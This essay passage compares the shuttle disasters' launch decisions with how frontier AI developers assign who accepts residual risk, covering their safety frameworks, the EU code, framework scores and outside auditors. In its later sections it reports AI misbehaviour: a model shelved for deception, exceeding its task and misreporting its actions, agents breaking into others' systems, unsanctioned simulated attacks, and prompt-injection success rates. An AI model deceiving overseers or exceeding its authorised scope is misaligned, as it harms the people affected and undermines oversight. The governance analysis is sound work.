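On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of foam insulation had struck its left wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, although the design requirements forbade it, and managers had come to see it mainly as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing, but managers obtained none.

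The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety office created after Challenger never became what the Rogers Commission intended. The office lacked direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, whose funding still came from the programmes and centres. The shuttle programme's managers, who were responsible for cost and schedule, could also waive safety requirements that conflicted with those goals.

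The board therefore called for an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements, decide on every waiver and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA had made its safety office independent on the organisation chart after Challenger, but the Columbia investigators wanted independent funding and an independent power to say no.

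NASA set up technical authorities but kept an accountable executive above them. Before the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because foam might still come off. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither official appealed, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle were damaged. Discovery came back safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin was right, since Challenger's O-rings had also held on many flights. Unlike Moore before the Challenger launch, though, Griffin knew who disagreed with him and why.

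### How far the comparison goes

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% on the engineers' figure and about one in a million on the managers' figure, so the managers, who were nearest the launch decision, had by far the worse estimate.

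In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers and engineers at Marshall followed the rules but, as a group, gradually came to treat growing damage to the seals as normal over successive flights. If she is right, their wish to launch may not explain why they accepted the risk, and a colleague with no deadline might have accepted it too. The signer would then need to be independent of the group's habits as well as its schedule, which favours an outsider.

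Both inquiries also studied disasters. Nobody held a comparable inquiry into launches that went well despite engineers' objections, or added up the losses from unnecessary delays. Two accidents can show how a dependent signer fails, but not how often this happens or whether an independent signer does better on average.

The retailer can try its agent on 1% of customers and switch it off if it performs badly, whereas a shuttle can't be recalled after launch. The closest parallel is that shuttle managers took comfort when damaged O-rings and falling foam had not yet caused a disaster, and a company may do the same when an agent exceeds its permissions without breaking anything. The shuttle is a better guide to the most capable models, whose mistakes may be irreversible and fall on outsiders, than to a refund agent.

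### Who decides at the frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI, publish frameworks for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons. These frameworks cover the model rather than the retailer's agent, so they do not determine whether 30 successful manipulations a year are acceptable. But they show how the companies with the most at stake divide the decision to accept risk.

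OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is unusually explicit about who accepts residual risk. A Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The group is therefore a weak adviser, and its members depend on the person they advise for reappointment.

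OpenAI's board may reverse a decision by the company's leadership, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee was to become an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay a release, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian law, the company will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. It must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might change that judgement.

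These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the guidelines would let each of several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, veto the run. Managers in charge of training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This is a sensible way to combine the two sides of the argument, because the people who want the run have a personal reason to make it safe and others can still stop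 it. But the vetoes apply to training, and the Safety Advisory Group has no veto over deployment.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The officer's approval looks like a second signature, but the policy's approval procedure has no rule for when the two disagree. The officer is also an insider. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder.

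Anthropic normally waits until after the decision to inform its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. But both must approve in advance if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. This check is well placed because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument especially tempting. The trust can also request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. It gained these powers in April, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

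Google DeepMind and Microsoft disclose less about who signs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version of its framework and replaced them in the next with an "appropriate governance function". Microsoft delegates the decision to designated senior executives.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can intervene |
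|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designate | The board may reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with feedback from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust must approve some risk reports |
| Google DeepMind | Not named | An unnamed governance function | Not named |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Designated senior executives | Internal audit reviews, without a stated veto |

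Any board can in principle dismiss its chief executive, so the last column lists only the powers the frameworks mention. None of the four gives an outside body the power to stop a launch.

The companies can also rewrite the rules that bind the signer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". That may be a good reason, and Anthropic published it, but an acceptance limit protects outsiders much less if the company can move it when keeping it would hurt the business.

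### The European code of practice

Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, finished in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, calls for developers to assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate.

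The code lets executives with a stake in the launch own its risks, but separates them from the person who monitors those risks. A developer can presume that it has met the requirement if, among other things, it assigns the risks to executives who also run activities such as research or product development, and assigns the monitoring to a different executive without those duties. A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees all of these executives.

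It also says a company should proceed only after determining that the risks are acceptable. Like Article 9 of the AI Act, it doesn't specify who makes that determination, so OpenAI's chief executive can keep the final decision as long as others oversee and monitor him.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks of twelve companies with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

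Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On decision-making, the companies did best at describing how they decide whether to launch, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They did much worse at naming who owns the risk. Microsoft scored 75%, Anthropic and NVIDIA scored 50%, and the other nine scored 25% or less. The median score was 0% both for having a management risk committee and for having an executive risk officer.

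| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for launch decisions | 75% | 75% | At least 50% | 75% |
| Named risk owners | 25% or less | 50% | 25% or less | 75% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% |
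| Governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% | 25% |

OpenAI's low score for ownership is surprising, since few companies state so plainly who accepts residual risk. But owning that risk means both accepting it when a model launches and managing it afterwards.

The study measures only written commitments, so a company's score may not reflect how carefully it works or whether it keeps its promises. The study uses a version of Anthropic's policy that predates the 2026 rewrite. SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, as the paper discloses. Because the criteria reward independent oversight, a high score can't be evidence that such oversight works.

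The most important finding here is that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A device manufacturer's signer checks results against limits the company set earlier. The signer at a frontier developer has much vaguer limits to check against, so the decision depends heavily on what that person wants.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A company with strong reasons to launch a model can still decide not to. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*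 (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its own actions.

This refusal to accept residual risk was commercially costly. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. It is evidence against the view that a signer who gains from a launch will always approve it.

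Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that no private company should make it. OpenAI's competitors have strong incentives to release their own models, and nothing obliges them to show the same restraint. Jackson proposes that governments assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

That argument is more persuasive about the next decision than about this one, where a regulator might have reached the same result more slowly. The harder problem is that outsiders see only some of the decisions. They learn of a shelved model when the company or a newspaper announces it, but they rarely learn how close an approved model came to failing. OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution by then. Its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems, and another scandal would have hurt it, so its refusal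 does not show what it would do in a year without such incidents.

Refusing the release did not remove all the risk either. Customers still had the older GPT-6 Astra. Britain's AI Security Institute had just found that it carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the shelved model's base, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

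### When the staff disagree

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

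The report doesn't establish how many employees have these doubts or whether they are right. The Thiokol engineers were also a small group, and their objections didn't reach Moore in 1986. Anthropic's written policy provides a better route for objections. The company sends internal criticism of a risk report to the chief executive, the board and the trust, and shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Both companies also let staff report breaches of their policies, but an engineer who thinks the company has followed its policy and is about to do something dangerous has no breach to report. She needs a way to raise her objection with whoever signs, and preferably with someone who can overrule the signer.

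### What an auditor may decide

More outsiders will soon review these decisions. Reuters (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

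An auditor can decide whether the evidence supports the company's claims, whether the controls work and whether the company followed its own procedure. She can refuse to give a favourable opinion and, if her contract allows it, publish her reasons. She cannot accept the risk for the company, because she lacks a senior executive's control, budget and responsibility for the benefits. If she approved the launch, she would be checking her own decision at the next audit. A law or contract can let her block the launch, as notified bodies can with medical devices, but somebody at the company would still have to accept the remaining risk.

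The scope of an audit therefore matters. Anthropic's roughly annual compliance review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right people signed without assessing whether they should have approved the risk. Its separate external review of risk reports covers the reasoning and the level of risk. The policy requires that review only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and also omits information an expert would need to judge the risk. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and cannot veto the decision, and they may finish after the company has made it.

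OpenAI has begun letting outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors, with protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such protocols are needed because, as Stelling and colleagues found, none of the twelve frameworks promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

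The way a company pays its auditor may matter as much as the auditor's powers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, checked their reports against a second measurement and later added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. It is still better evidence than either shuttle inquiry that independence changes behaviour, but it concerns the person who checks rather than the person who signs.

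The retailer could copy the main features cheaply. Its board, rather than the chief operating officer, could choose the auditor, fix the fee in advance and receive the report directly. If the auditor ran her own 3,000 simulated attacks and 45 succeeded instead of 30, she could insist that the acceptance record show the higher figure. The chief operating officer would then have to decide whether 45 successes were tolerable, knowing that the board had read the same report.
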